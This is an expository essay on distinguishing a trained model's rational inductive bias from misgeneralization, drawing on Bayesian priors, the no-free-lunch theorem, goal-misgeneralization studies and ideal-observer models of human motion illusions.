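# Telling rational inductive bias from misgeneralization in trained models

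## Inductive bias, misgeneralization and the need for a standard

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it until it answers well on a set of examples, then release it into settings where many of the inputs are new. Some of its answers there will surprise them. The model may have made the best guess its evidence allowed and happened to be wrong, or it may have learned the wrong thing in training. The first case calls for better information and the second for different training, but the two can look identical from outside. Vision scientists met the same problem with perceptual illusions, some of which they now explain as best estimates from poor data.

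### One photograph in two places

Suppose a classifier has to label a blurred photograph "wolf" or "dog". The animal looks rather wolfish: a wolf would produce a picture like this five times as often as a dog would. How probable the observed data are under each possible state of the world is the *likelihood*, and here it favours "wolf" by 5 to 1. The photograph comes from a town where 99% of such animals are dogs. That figure is the *prior*, which gives the probability of each state before anyone looks at the picture. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying odds:

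P(wolf | photo) / P(dog | photo) = [P(wolf) / P(dog)] × [P(photo | wolf) / P(photo | dog)]

In the town, the right-hand side is 1/99 × 5, so the odds of wolf to dog are 5 to 99. The resulting probabilities are called the *posterior*, and the posterior for "wolf" is 5/104, about 5%. "Dog" is therefore the best answer, even though the picture looks more like a wolf. That answer will be wrong for about one in twenty such photographs, and no other way of interpreting the same blurred image would be wrong less often.

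If the same photograph comes from a wildlife park with equal numbers of wolves and dogs, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 5 to 1, and the probability of "wolf" is about 83%. A classifier that still answers "dog" is making an error.

All this assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A *loss function* assigns a cost to each kind of error, and the best answer depends on it too. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, work through the arithmetic for medical software, where missing a disease and raising a false alarm rarely cost the same. If correct answers cost nothing, the rule for the photograph is to answer "wolf" whenever its probability exceeds

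cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed wolf).

If a missed wolf and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Once a missed wolf is about twenty times as bad, the threshold falls below 5/104, the probability in the town that the animal is a wolf. A shepherd there could then sensibly act on "wolf" while believing that the animal is very probably a dog.

The situations a model learned from make up its *training distribution*, and those in which people use it make up its *deployment distribution*. If developers train the classifier in the town and then install it in the park, the two differ, and the habit that worked well in training produces errors. These errors are easy to fix without retraining. Flores and colleagues give the standard correction, which divides the model's answer by the old prior odds and multiplies the result by the new ones. Here,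 the model's answer of 5/99 divided by the old odds of 1/99 is 5, and multiplying by the new odds of 1 leaves 5. But the correction works only if the model's scores can be interpreted as probabilities and nothing has changed except the proportions of wolves and dogs, so wolves in the park must look the way they did in the town.

Software for identifying wildlife already does something similar. *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2019) uses the image for the likelihood and the place where it was taken for the prior. *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023) uses 282,974 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings, and combines an image classifier with a model of where each of 39,444 species lives. The classifier had learned nothing about geography. The range model lowers the probability of any species that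 does not usually occur at the location, as a naturalist would with a blurred picture. This makes the software more likely to misidentify an animal that has strayed outside its range.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The town's prior could come from a count of animals, but a learner also needs preferences that no count can supply. This is because its examples never cover every input, and many rules that agree on the examples disagree elsewhere. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit its training data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no such bias could only repeat the examples it had stored, since nothing would favour any one answer to a new case.

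W. V. O. Quine illustrated the problem with a story about a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, animal, white thing, that particular rabbit, or undetached rabbit parts. As Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) recount in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, the story prompted developmental psychologists to look for the biases that let children learn words anyway. One is the shape bias, the tendency to extend a new name to things of the same shape more than to things of the same colour. Ritter and colleagues gave a similar test to Inception, an image-recognition network. It matched objects by shape 68% of the time on photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on a set the researchers had assembled, where an even split between shape and colour would give 50%. They also compared networks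 that differed only in their random starting values. These classified images about equally well, but the strength of their shape bias varied greatly, so good performance in training does not reveal which bias a network has.

The no-free-lunch theorem is the mathematical form of the claim that learning requires a bias. David Wolpert proved a version of it in 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes that version, every learner has an accuracy of 50% on unseen examples when averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by counting. Its example is an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. Given that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and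 11 to 11, the task is to predict what it maps 0 to.

Most people would say 0. But 19<sup>16</sup> functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and for each of the nineteen possible values, exactly 19<sup>15</sup> of them assign that value to 0. A learner that began with equal belief in every function and applied Bayes' rule correctly would still give each answer a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw the observations.

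Although *f*(*x*) = *x* seems simpler than its rivals, counting functions gives no reason to prefer it. One rival is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, which passes through the same three points and gives 9 at 0. The usual advice in statistics is to choose from a small family of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. The straight lines form such a family, with 361 members. But fixing the rival's cubic and squared terms and varying the other two coefficients also gives a family of 361. The second family looks rigged, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that counting does not distinguish the two, and that the feeling that one is rigged is itself the inductive bias.

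Researchers disagree about how much the no free lunch theorem matters in practice. Goldblum and colleagues argue that it averages over all possible datasets, nearly all of which are random noise that no short computer program could reproduce, whereas real datasets have a great deal of structure. They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the domains they were designed for. When they converted tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images, networks built for vision still generalized. Language models with random, untrained weights also favoured simple sequences of numbers.

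That is good evidence that the biases of current networks suit many real problems, but it does not show that experience alone could have justified those biases. Ebtekar and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. Defending a bias by its past successes requires generalizing from past problems to the next one, and the same counting argument applies to that generalization. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which creatures survive each day only if their inborn function gives the right output. If the initial population contains every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

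A bias is not a defect in a trained model, because a model without one could learn nothing. A bias is good or bad only relative to the problems the model will meet. The prior in favour of dogs, for example, was good in the town but bad in the park.

### What the word "misgeneralization" assumes

*Misgeneralization* is behaviour on new inputs that departs from what the designers intended, despite good training performance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two versions of a model, with different internal settings, can both score well on the training data but behave differently on later inputs. Which version training produces depends on the model's inductive bias and on chance, such as its random starting values. If training produces the wrong version, the results in deployment may be very bad, and the problem cannot be detected from the training scores.

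A well-known demonstration in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) also involves wolves. Researchers trained a classifier on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Classifying by the animal and classifying by the snow both fit those photographs. The classifier used the snow. On sixty further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers had made it bad on purpose to see whether people would notice, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It contrasts with the classifier in the town, which used the animal's appearance correctly but went wrong in the park because of its prior.

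An unintended rule need not even fit the training data as well as the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on a result by the statistician Sumio Watanabe about learners that follow Bayes' rule. To a good approximation, such a learner gives most of its posterior probability to whichever solution has the lowest value of

*n* × ℓ + λ × log *n*,

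where *n* is the number of examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss on them and λ measures its complexity. The first term grows faster, so with enough data accuracy wins. With less data a simpler and slightly worse solution can come out ahead. If the intended solution has a loss lower by 0.01 but a λ higher by 5, the simpler one leads until *n* reaches roughly 4,200. Ordinary training only resembles Bayesian inference, and the step from one to the other is a hypothesis. Still, the result means that "rational" and "misgeneralized" are not opposites. A learner could weigh its evidence impeccably and settle on a rule that nobody wanted.

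Some people dislike the word "misgeneralization" for reasons like these. In the online post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects that it suggests a system extending some concept badly, when the system may never have had the concept. He argues that primates who invent contraception are not misapplying an idea of genetic fitness, because they were never pursuing any such idea. A commenter named Joe objects more broadly that the word implies there is a natural, correct generalization from which the model has strayed. The counting argument above implies that there is no such generalization, because an enormous number of continuations fit the training data and the designers happen to want one of them.

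In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had always rewarded the color yellow and the line shape together, so the rewards alone don't settle whether this was a mistake. In goal misgeneralization, a model stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The researchers apply the term here only on the condition that someone meant the program to collect lines.

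Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered Joe with a comparison to ordinary software. When a programmer's code does something other than what she wanted, she says that it behaved incorrectly. She is judging it by her specification or the plan in her head, so the standard comes from the intended use and no natural standard is needed. Joe granted that this usage was not entirely wrong, but still thought the word was likely to confuse people.

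Byrnes's reply seems enough to justify keeping the word, provided it carries only this meaning. But if the designers never considered the choice between colour and shape, there is no intention for the program to depart from. Even a clear intention determines only whether the outcome was wanted, not whether the model drew a sensible conclusion from the evidence it had.

When the classifier that moved from town to park labels a wolf "dog", it is at fault by the standard of its owners, who want wolves labelled as wolves. Whether it also misused its evidence depends on what it received and what its training showed. If it receives only the blurred animal, with no sign that it has left the town, "dog" is the best answer its training could support, and whoever installed it without correcting the prior is responsible for the failure. If it also receives the location, and its training showed how the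 mix of animals varies from place to place, the same answer means that it ignored evidence it could have used.

Knowing that something has changed is not enough either. For example, suppose the classifier computes a wolfishness score that averages +1 for wolves and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With equal numbers of each, the best cut-off is 0. In a new place, the average score over all animals rises to 0.8. A different camera may have added 0.8 to every score, in which case the cut-off should also rise to 0.8. Or 90% of the animals there may be wolves, which gives the same average but lowers the best cut-off to about −1.1. Raising the cut-off to match the average corrects the first case but makes the second worse than leaving the cut-off at 0. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) contains a general proof of this conflict.

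Judging whether a surprising behaviour is reasonable or faulty requires knowing the model's circumstances. For the wolf and the dog, we need to know how common each animal is where the model is used, how each tends to look in a photograph, how harmful each mistake is, what information the model received, and what its owners wanted from it. The example stipulates all of these, but with a real trained network someone has to find them out.

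## How an ideal observer explains a motion illusion

A person who misjudges how fast something is moving may have a faulty visual system or may be making a good guess from a poor image. To find out which, vision scientists build an *ideal observer*, a calculation of the best possible answer to a task given the available data, a prior and a loss function. They then check whether people make errors in the same cases as the ideal observer, and in the same direction. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) did this in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* for a group of illusions that had not looked like good guesses.

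The idea behind the method is older. In his lecture *The Facts of Perception* (1878), the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as "unconscious inferences". In his account, each inference combines a new sense impression with a rule formed by past experience. We no longer remember the experiences that formed the rule, much as an adult understands a word without remembering when he learned it. Hatfield (2001), in *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, finds forerunners in Ptolemy and the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen. Both held that people see an object's size by combining the angle it fills at the eye with its distance, and Alhazen added that this judgement is too quick and habitual to notice.

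In *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, a commentary published alongside the motion paper, Geisler and Kersten (2002) explain how an ideal observer makes Helmholtz's account quantitative. Their example is an oval image on the retina, which could come from an oval seen face-on or from a circle tilted away from the viewer. The ideal observer applies Bayes' rule to every combination of shape and tilt, with a prior that might favour nearly circular shapes, and then picks the combination with the lowest expected loss.

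### The aperture problem

Suppose that a long, straight edge drifts behind a small round hole. Sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing in the hole, so only its motion at right angles to itself is visible. An edge slanted at 45° and moving right at a speed of 10 looks exactly like one moving at right angles to itself at about 7.1. Infinitely many other velocities would look the same, and on a graph of vertical speed against horizontal speed they form a straight line, which vision scientists call a constraint line.

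This is the *aperture problem*, which arises in any visual system, biological or artificial, that starts by measuring small patches of the image. One remedy is to combine patches. Two differently slanted edges of the same object give two constraint lines, which cross at the object's true velocity.

People do not reliably see the velocity at the crossing. Much of the evidence comes from plaids, patterns made by laying one set of moving stripes over another. People sometimes see a plaid move in its true direction and sometimes see something closer to the *vector average*, the average of the velocities that the two sets of stripes appear to have when each is shown alone. The same thing happens with a thin rhombus that moves horizontally. When its contrast with the background is high, it appears to move horizontally, but at low contrast it appears to move diagonally. A fat rhombus appears to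 move horizontally at either contrast. According to Geisler and Kersten, researchers usually attribute such oddities to imprecise neural machinery.

### Building the observer

Weiss and colleagues began with a standard assumption in the study of motion, that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. Let *I*<sub>x</sub> and *I*<sub>y</sub> be the rates at which brightness changes across the image, horizontally and vertically, and let *I*<sub>t</sub> be the rate at which it changes over time at a fixed point. A pattern with horizontal speed *v*<sub>x</sub> and vertical speed *v*<sub>y</sub> then satisfies

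*I*<sub>x</sub>*v*<sub>x</sub> + *I*<sub>y</sub>*v*<sub>y</sub> + *I*<sub>t</sub> = 0.

This is one equation with two unknowns, and its solutions are the constraint line.

Real measurements are noisy, so the left-hand side will rarely be exactly zero even for the true velocity. Weiss and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The likelihood of a velocity in a small patch is then proportional to

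exp[−Σ(*I*<sub>x</sub>*v*<sub>x</sub> + *I*<sub>y</sub>*v*<sub>y</sub> + *I*<sub>t</sub>)² / 2σ²],

where the sum runs over the points in the patch. Along an edge this turns the constraint line into a fuzzy band. At a corner, where the patch contains edges with different slants, the likelihood gathers around the true velocity instead. Lowering the contrast shrinks all the brightness changes but leaves the noise as it was, so the likelihood spreads out. With no contrast at all, every velocity fits equally well.

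The prior is a second bell curve, centred on zero velocity, with standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>. It makes slow motion more probable than fast motion and all directions equally probable.

Weiss and colleagues combined the evidence by multiplying the prior by the likelihoods from every location in the image. *Slow and Smooth* (Weiss and Adelson, 1998), an earlier and longer treatment, explains this step using the example of a woman who wants to know the temperature outside. One messenger confidently reports 80 degrees, another hesitantly reports 60, and she knows that 90 is typical for the season. She should give the confident messenger more weight and also take the season into account. But she can multiply the probabilities only if the messengers gathered their evidence independently. If one had copied the other's thermometer reading, she would count that reading twice. Likewise, multiplying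 the likelihoods across an image is correct only if the noise at each location is independent and all the locations share one velocity.

The most probable velocity is the solution of two equations:

(Σ*I*<sub>x</sub>² + *r*) *v*<sub>x</sub> + (Σ*I*<sub>x</sub>*I*<sub>y</sub>) *v*<sub>y</sub> = −Σ*I*<sub>x</sub>*I*<sub>t</sub>

(Σ*I*<sub>x</sub>*I*<sub>y</sub>) *v*<sub>x</sub> + (Σ*I*<sub>y</sub>² + *r*) *v*<sub>y</sub> = −Σ*I*<sub>y</sub>*I*<sub>t</sub>

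The sums cover the whole image, and *r* is (σ/σ<sub>p</sub>)². Everything else in the equations comes from the image, so the ratio of noise to prior width is the only free parameter. Doubling both σ and σ<sub>p</sub> makes the observer less certain but leaves its estimate unchanged. The choice of loss function hardly matters, because the posterior is a bell curve. Its peak, the most probable velocity, is also its mean, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

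For vertical stripes that move sideways, the equations reduce to an estimated speed equal to the true speed multiplied by Σ*I*<sub>x</sub>² / (Σ*I*<sub>x</sub>² + *r*). If the sum is nine times *r*, the estimate is 90% of the true speed. Halving the contrast halves every brightness change, which cuts the sum to a quarter and lowers the estimate to 69% of the true speed. The stripes should therefore look slower at low contrast, as they do to people.

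### Why the best estimate is biased

An estimate that is systematically too slow does not sound like the best available. A case with motion along a single line shows why it can be. Weiss and Adelson give the general rule, which is to average the measurement and the centre of the prior, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Since this prior is centred on zero, the rule becomes

estimate = measured speed × prior width² / (prior width² + noise²).

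For a measured speed of 10 and a prior width of 5, the estimate is 10 × 25/26, or about 9.6, when the noise in the measured speed has a standard deviation of 1. It falls to 10 × 25/50, or 5.0, when the standard deviation is 5.

When the noise is 5, a reading of 10 can come from an object moving at 10, a faster object with an error that made the reading too low, or a slower object with an error that made it too high. Slow objects are more common than fast ones, so readings of 10 come from slower objects much more often than from faster ones. The average true speed across all readings of 10 is 5.0, which is why the ideal observer halves the measurement.

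Halving every measurement lowers the mean squared error, the average squared difference between estimate and truth, from 25 to 12.5. An observer who trusts every measurement has an error of 25, the variance of the noise. Halving the measurements also halves the noise, which cuts its contribution to a quarter, 6.25. But the estimate now misses half of the true speed. True speeds have an average square of 25 under this prior, so the missing half adds another 6.25. Keeping 40% or 60% of each measurement would give 13, and no other fraction does as well as one half. With noise of 1, the best estimate only lowers the error from 1 to 0.96.

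Halving the measurement reduces the average error across many objects but increases it for some of them. For an object moving at 10, halving gives a mean squared error of 31.25, which is worse than the 25 from trusting the measurement. Halving does worse at any speed above about 8.7, but under this prior only about one object in twelve moves that fast. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, state the general result that the observer does better on average than by trusting the measurements, provided that the prior is valid.

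### From slow speeds to wrong directions

The prior is the same for every direction, yet it produces errors in direction as well as speed. In this example, a rhombus moves right at a speed of 10, and the prior width is again 5. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses one measurement from each of two adjacent sides and ignores the corners. The lines perpendicular to these sides might point 40° and 50° above the horizontal in a thin rhombus, and 10° and 80° above it in a fat one. The observer's estimates of direction, in degrees above the true horizontal path, are as follows.

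| Shape | High contrast (noise 0.2) | Low contrast (noise 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Thin rhombus | 3° | 40° |
| Fat rhombus | 0° | 3° |

The thin rhombus's two constraint lines are nearly parallel, so a long stretch of velocities lies close to both. When the noise is low, only velocities near the crossing fit the data. When the noise is high, the whole stretch fits fairly well, and the prior shifts the estimate towards the slow end, which is near the vector average at about 45°. The fat rhombus's constraint lines cross at a wide angle, so few velocities lie close to both, and the prior has little effect on the estimate.

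The result also depends on the form of the noise. Weiss and Adelson worked through some alternatives for two edges. With no noise, the prior makes no difference and the estimate is the velocity where the two lines cross. If every velocity within a fixed distance of a line fits equally well, the estimate is the slower of the two perpendicular velocities. They got something close to the vector average only with likelihoods that fade gradually.

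### Comparison with people

Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses, ranging from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a computer mouse. Each person saw 100 presentations. The perceived direction got steadily closer to the true direction as the rhombus got fatter, and the ideal observer's predictions matched this closely. The researchers had set the free parameter by hand to fit the data, so some agreement was expected. But when they made the parameter ten times smaller or ten times larger, the predictions kept the same pattern. No setting could make the observer more accurate for thin rhombuses than for fat ones, or more accurate at low contrast than at high, so the model could not have fit the data if people had shown the opposite pattern.

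The other tests used published results from different laboratories. In one experiment, people reported which way a field of lines was moving. The lines were tilted so that when they moved upward, the part of their motion perpendicular to their length was downward. At low contrast, people scored far below chance. Guessing would have put them at chance, so they must have seen the wrong direction. The original researchers had proposed two mechanisms, one that follows the ends of lines and works mainly at high contrast, and another that follows the lines themselves and takes over at low contrast. The ideal observer makes the same mistake without a second mechanism, because the perpendicular motion is slower than the true one.

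Plaids gave several more tests. In a type I plaid, the true direction lies between the perpendicular directions of the two sets of stripes, whereas in a type II plaid it lies outside both. The vector average always lies between them, so its direction is badly wrong for type II. One subject viewed low-contrast plaids of both types, with the stripes always 22.3° apart. The type I plaids appeared to move in the true direction and the type II plaids about 55° away from it. The ideal observer shows the same difference between the types, because the vector average of a type II plaid is much slower than its true motion. As the angle between the stripes increases, the direction people see shifts gradually towards the true one. The ideal observer reproduces this shift, which neither the vector average nor the crossing of the constraint lines can explain alone. When one set of stripes has more contrast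 than the other, both people and the ideal observer are biased towards the perpendicular direction of the higher-contrast set, and this bias shrinks as the contrast of the whole plaid rises.

These comparisons are looser than the phrase "one free parameter" suggests. Weiss and colleagues set the parameter by hand for each experiment and kept it constant across that experiment's conditions. They reset it because people probably differ in their noise levels, and earlier work had found large individual differences in these illusions. To predict the percentage of correct answers in the line experiment, they also had to add random noise to the observer's decisions, with its size set by hand. Several of the comparisons use a single subject. The tests therefore support the direction of each effect, and how it changes across conditions, much better than its exact size.

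The ideal observer's clearest quantitative failure was on the simplest illusion, the apparent slowing of low-contrast stripes. When people compare two sets of stripes, their judgement depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two contrasts, and the relation is nearly linear. The ideal observer predicts the slowing, but its curve has the wrong shape and changes somewhat depending on whether the higher-contrast stripes have 40% or 70% contrast. Other researchers measured how strongly each of their subjects responded to different contrasts, then used these perceived contrasts in the model instead of the physical ones. The model's predictions then generally agreed with the data. This correction is reasonable because it came from a separate task, though it makes the model less simple.

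Geisler and Kersten were not surprised that a model with so few adjustable parameters fit imperfectly. They suggested that the assumed prior or likelihood might have the wrong shape, and that neurons have a limited range and speed of response. Natural selection may also have produced a system that is good but not optimal. Any of these explanations could be true, but they could also be used to defend the ideal observer against any evidence.

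### One assumption and many illusions

The account is persuasive because it explains a lot with few assumptions. Nobody doubts that visual measurements are noisy, so the preference for slow motion is the main assumption that needs defending. Weiss and colleagues did not add a preference for diagonal motion to explain the thin rhombus, or a rule about line endings to explain the tilted lines.

Rival theories had added parts to account for people's errors. Weiss and Adelson describe one that averaged the outputs of two pathways, with the second making the estimate more accurate. In this theory, the second pathway started late, to explain why people make larger errors with brief displays, and its response was halved at the edge of vision, where errors are also larger. Another theory held that people track blobs in the pattern and explained the cases where they fail by calling those blobs "suboptimal".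 Weiss and Adelson object that a theory of this kind can fit practically any result by assuming that the accurate mechanism is active whenever people are accurate. Critics have since made a similar complaint about Bayesian models, because researchers can choose the priors to suit the data.

The slow-speed prior did at least lead to predictions beyond the data that Weiss and colleagues had. If each person has a characteristic ratio of noise to prior width, the sizes of different illusions should be correlated across people. Someone who greatly underestimates the speed of faint stripes should also make large errors with type II plaids. The approach also extends to other kinds of motion. A fat ellipse that rotates rigidly appears to change shape, while a thin one appears rigid. The model in the 2002 paper cannot address this because it gives the whole image a single velocity. Weiss and Adelson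 account for it with a prior for motion that is slow and smooth, meaning that neighbouring points tend to move alike.

Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had "no direct evidence", theoretical or empirical, for their prior or their noise model. Geisler and Kersten thought slow motion probably is more common, but called the specific distribution an educated guess. Stocker and Simoncelli later estimated the prior from people's judgements of speed and found that it gave fast motion more probability than a bell curve does. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, found that the slowing effect of low contrast weakens at high speeds. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, point out that the true distribution is hard to measure because the speed of an image on the retina depends on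 how the eyes, head and body move as well as on the scene.

The missing evidence matters because the illusions alone cannot establish that the estimates are optimal. People see as though slow motion were more common, but a visual system with a mistaken prior would do the same. In the one-dimensional case with noise of 5, halving each measurement was best because true speeds had a spread of 5. If their spread were really 10, halving would produce the same illusions, but its mean squared error would be 31.25, and the observer would do better to use the measurements unchanged.

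## Checking an assumed prior against the world

To check whether an assumed prior matches the environment, researchers must separately measure how often each state of the world occurs and what people expect. The frequencies are hard to measure for speeds on the retina but much easier for the tilt of edges, because photographs record tilt.

### Edges in photographs

In an experiment that Seriès and Seitz review, five people compared two clusters of small striped patches and judged which way their average tilts differed. Some clusters had patches that all tilted the same way, while others had tilts that varied with a standard deviation of about 22°, which made the average harder to judge. A varied cluster looked closer to vertical or horizontal than a uniform cluster with the same average. The difference reached 12° at some tilts and disappeared when the average was exactly vertical, horizontal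 or diagonal.

A prior in favour of vertical and horizontal edges predicts this pattern, since a prior should have more influence when the data are noisier. The researchers inferred each person's prior from the judgements and found peaks at vertical and horizontal. They then measured the tilt of edges in a large collection of photographs and found that vertical and horizontal edges were the most common there too, by a similar margin. An ideal observer that took its prior from the photographs made much the same errors as people, whereas one that treated all tilts as equally probable did not.

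Nobody had adjusted the photographs' statistics to fit the judgements, so this result is more convincing than a prior chosen to explain an illusion. It assumes that photographs resemble what people see, though photographers usually hold the camera level. However, *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) describes evidence from infants' viewpoint, in which vertical and horizontal edges already predominate at three weeks of age. It also describes experiments on kittens that grew up seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines and later behaved as if blind to the other orientation.

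How common a tilt is may affect the likelihood as well as the prior. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) relies on the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that a visual system with limited resources devotes most of them to what it sees most often. In the paper's version, precision at each tilt is proportional to how common that tilt is. If one tilt is twice as common as another, people should be able to detect a difference half as large around it. This makes likelihoods near vertical and horizontal lopsided, which can push judgements away from the most common tilts. Researchers have reported such biases. So a bias away from what is common doesn't necessarily mean that the observer has the wrong prior.

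### Do people expect slow motion because it is common?

Without a good count of retinal speeds, Stocker and Simoncelli, in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception* (2006), worked only from people's judgements. Five people saw pairs of drifting patterns with various speeds and contrasts, and chose the faster one in each pair. If the prior is smooth, the ideal observer's average error is approximately

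bias = slope of the logarithm of the prior × (width of the likelihood)².

How much a person's estimates vary over repeated trials gives the width, and the bias then gives the slope. If the prior falls as speed increases, the slope is negative and the person underestimates speed. Doubling the width makes the bias four times as large.

For all five people, the inferred prior gave lower probability to higher speeds. The model used 18 adjustable numbers per person and fitted the judgements nearly as well as separate curves for all 72 conditions, which needed 144 numbers. Even without the mathematical limits on inferring a prior this way, the result would show only what people expect, not how common slow motion actually is.

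Some indirect evidence suggests that speed priors reflect the environment. Seriès and Seitz explain that when a person moves, the scene streams outwards at the edge of vision, so the prior there should favour outward motion over stillness. Stationary objects there do often seem to drift outwards, and objects moving inwards at 7° per second can look stationary.

If priors come from experience, new experience should change them. People judging the slant of an ellipse tend at first to assume it is a tilted circle. Seriès and Seitz report that after long exposure to ellipses of random shapes, people relied less on this assumption and more on the depth information from having two eyes. In 2011, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès found a similar change in expectations about speed. After several days of practice with fast-moving lines, people became less prone to see slanted lines as moving at right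 angles to their length, which is the slowest motion that fits the image. So the expectation of slowness is at least partly learned, though it could still have been wrong before the training.

The strongest evidence against the slow-speed account comes from fast motion. A prior that always falls with speed can only make faint patterns look slower. Yet Thompson, Brooks and Hammett reported in 2006 that faint patterns look faster than bold ones when both move quickly. Hassan and Hammett, in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed* (2015), found the same reversal in five people. In bright conditions, faint stripes looked slower when up to 8 of them passed a point each second, and faster when 16 did. In dim conditions, faint stripes already no longer looked slower at 8 per second.

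Hassan and Hammett also found that people could compare the speeds of two faint patterns about as precisely as those of two bold ones. If low contrast does not make the measurements noisier, the prior should gain no influence and faint patterns should not look slower. But a study of five people can easily miss a difference in precision, and several other studies have found one.

Hassan and Hammett favour an older explanation, in which the brain compares the outputs of two channels, one tuned to slow motion and one to fast. Low contrast weakens whichever channel is responding less, so slow patterns look slower and fast patterns look faster. Sotiropoulos and colleagues found that a model combining these channels with a slow-speed prior fitted their 2014 data better than the prior alone. Hassan and Hammett object that the combined model had ten free parameters and that its best-fitting channels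 no longer looked biologically plausible.

The reversal is also in dispute. Hassan and Hammett saw it with stripes moving no faster than 8° per second, but Stocker and Simoncelli did not see it in any of their subjects, even at 12° per second. The disagreement must therefore depend on something besides speed, perhaps the patterns used. Stocker and Simoncelli noted that their model could fit a reversal if the prior rose again at high speeds. That would mean people expect very fast motion more than moderately fast motion, a new claim about the world that would need its own evidence.

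### The same illusion without a slow-speed prior

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, proposed that faint patterns seem slower because of a different regularity. They trained a small neural network, MotionNet, on 64,000 six-frame clips of patches from 200 photographs sliding across a 32-by-32-pixel window. Each combination of eight directions and eight speeds had 1,000 clips, so slow motion was no more common than fast. On new clips, MotionNet got both speed and direction right about 80% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

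MotionNet judged faint stripes to be slower than bold ones, even though slow speeds were no more common than fast ones in its training. It also reproduced the rhombus illusion, including the difference between thin and fat rhombuses.

Rideaux and Welchman looked inside the network to find out why. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and adds a constant, called an offset. Lowering the contrast shrinks the inputs but not the offset, so the offset has more influence on the result. In MotionNet's output layer, the offsets were larger for slower speeds, with a correlation of −0.99. The network then exponentiates the totals to get probabilities, so adding to a total multiplies a probability, much as a prior would. In effect, MotionNet had acquired a bias toward slow speeds, even though they were no more common than fast ones in its world.

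The preference came from the photographs. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness. A slow clip covers less of the photograph than a fast one, so its brightness usually varies less. Rideaux and Welchman measured the contrast of 5,000 clips as the standard deviation of brightness over all points and frames. Contrast had a correlation of 0.19 with speed, which is weak but makes low contrast a sign of slow motion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that slow and fast clips are equally common, and that 60% of the slow ones but only 40% of the fast ones have low contrast. A low-contrast clip then has a 60% probability of being slow, and because the prior is even, this preference comes entirely from the likelihood.

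To test this explanation, Rideaux and Welchman changed the training clips. When they raised the contrast of slow clips and lowered that of fast ones, the new networks had larger offsets for fast speeds and judged faint stripes to be faster. Blurring the photographs, which makes neighbouring points more alike, strengthened the slow bias, and sharpening them weakened it. The researchers also trained networks with twice as many slow clips as fast ones, or the reverse. Both kinds still judged faint stripes to be slower. This last test is less decisive than the others, because a steeper imbalance than two to one might have had more effect.

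In a similar experiment, MotionNet developed more units tuned to horizontal and vertical motion than to diagonal motion, although all directions were equally common in training. Rotating the photographs by 45° reversed this preference, and training on round dots removed it. The preference therefore came from the edges in the still photographs.

### The test on people

If the slowing comes from people relying on a slow-speed prior, anything that makes speed harder to measure should make motion look slower. If they rely instead on the link between contrast and speed, only contrast should matter. Rideaux and Welchman tested these predictions on eight people, seven of whom did not know the purpose of the study. In each trial, two patches of drifting stripes appeared for 0.7 seconds, and the person chose the one that had moved faster on average. The reference patch had 50% contrast and a steady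 speed. The test patch came in three versions: one like the reference, one with 10% contrast, and one with 50% contrast whose speed jittered from frame to frame without changing its average. Each person made 1,512 judgements.

The faint stripes looked significantly slower than the ordinary ones (*p* = 0.002), but the jittery stripes did not (*p* = 0.176). People judged the jittery stripes less consistently than the faint ones, so a slow-speed prior should have reduced the apparent speed of the jittery stripes more. Instead, the bias was larger for the faint stripes (*p* = 0.008).

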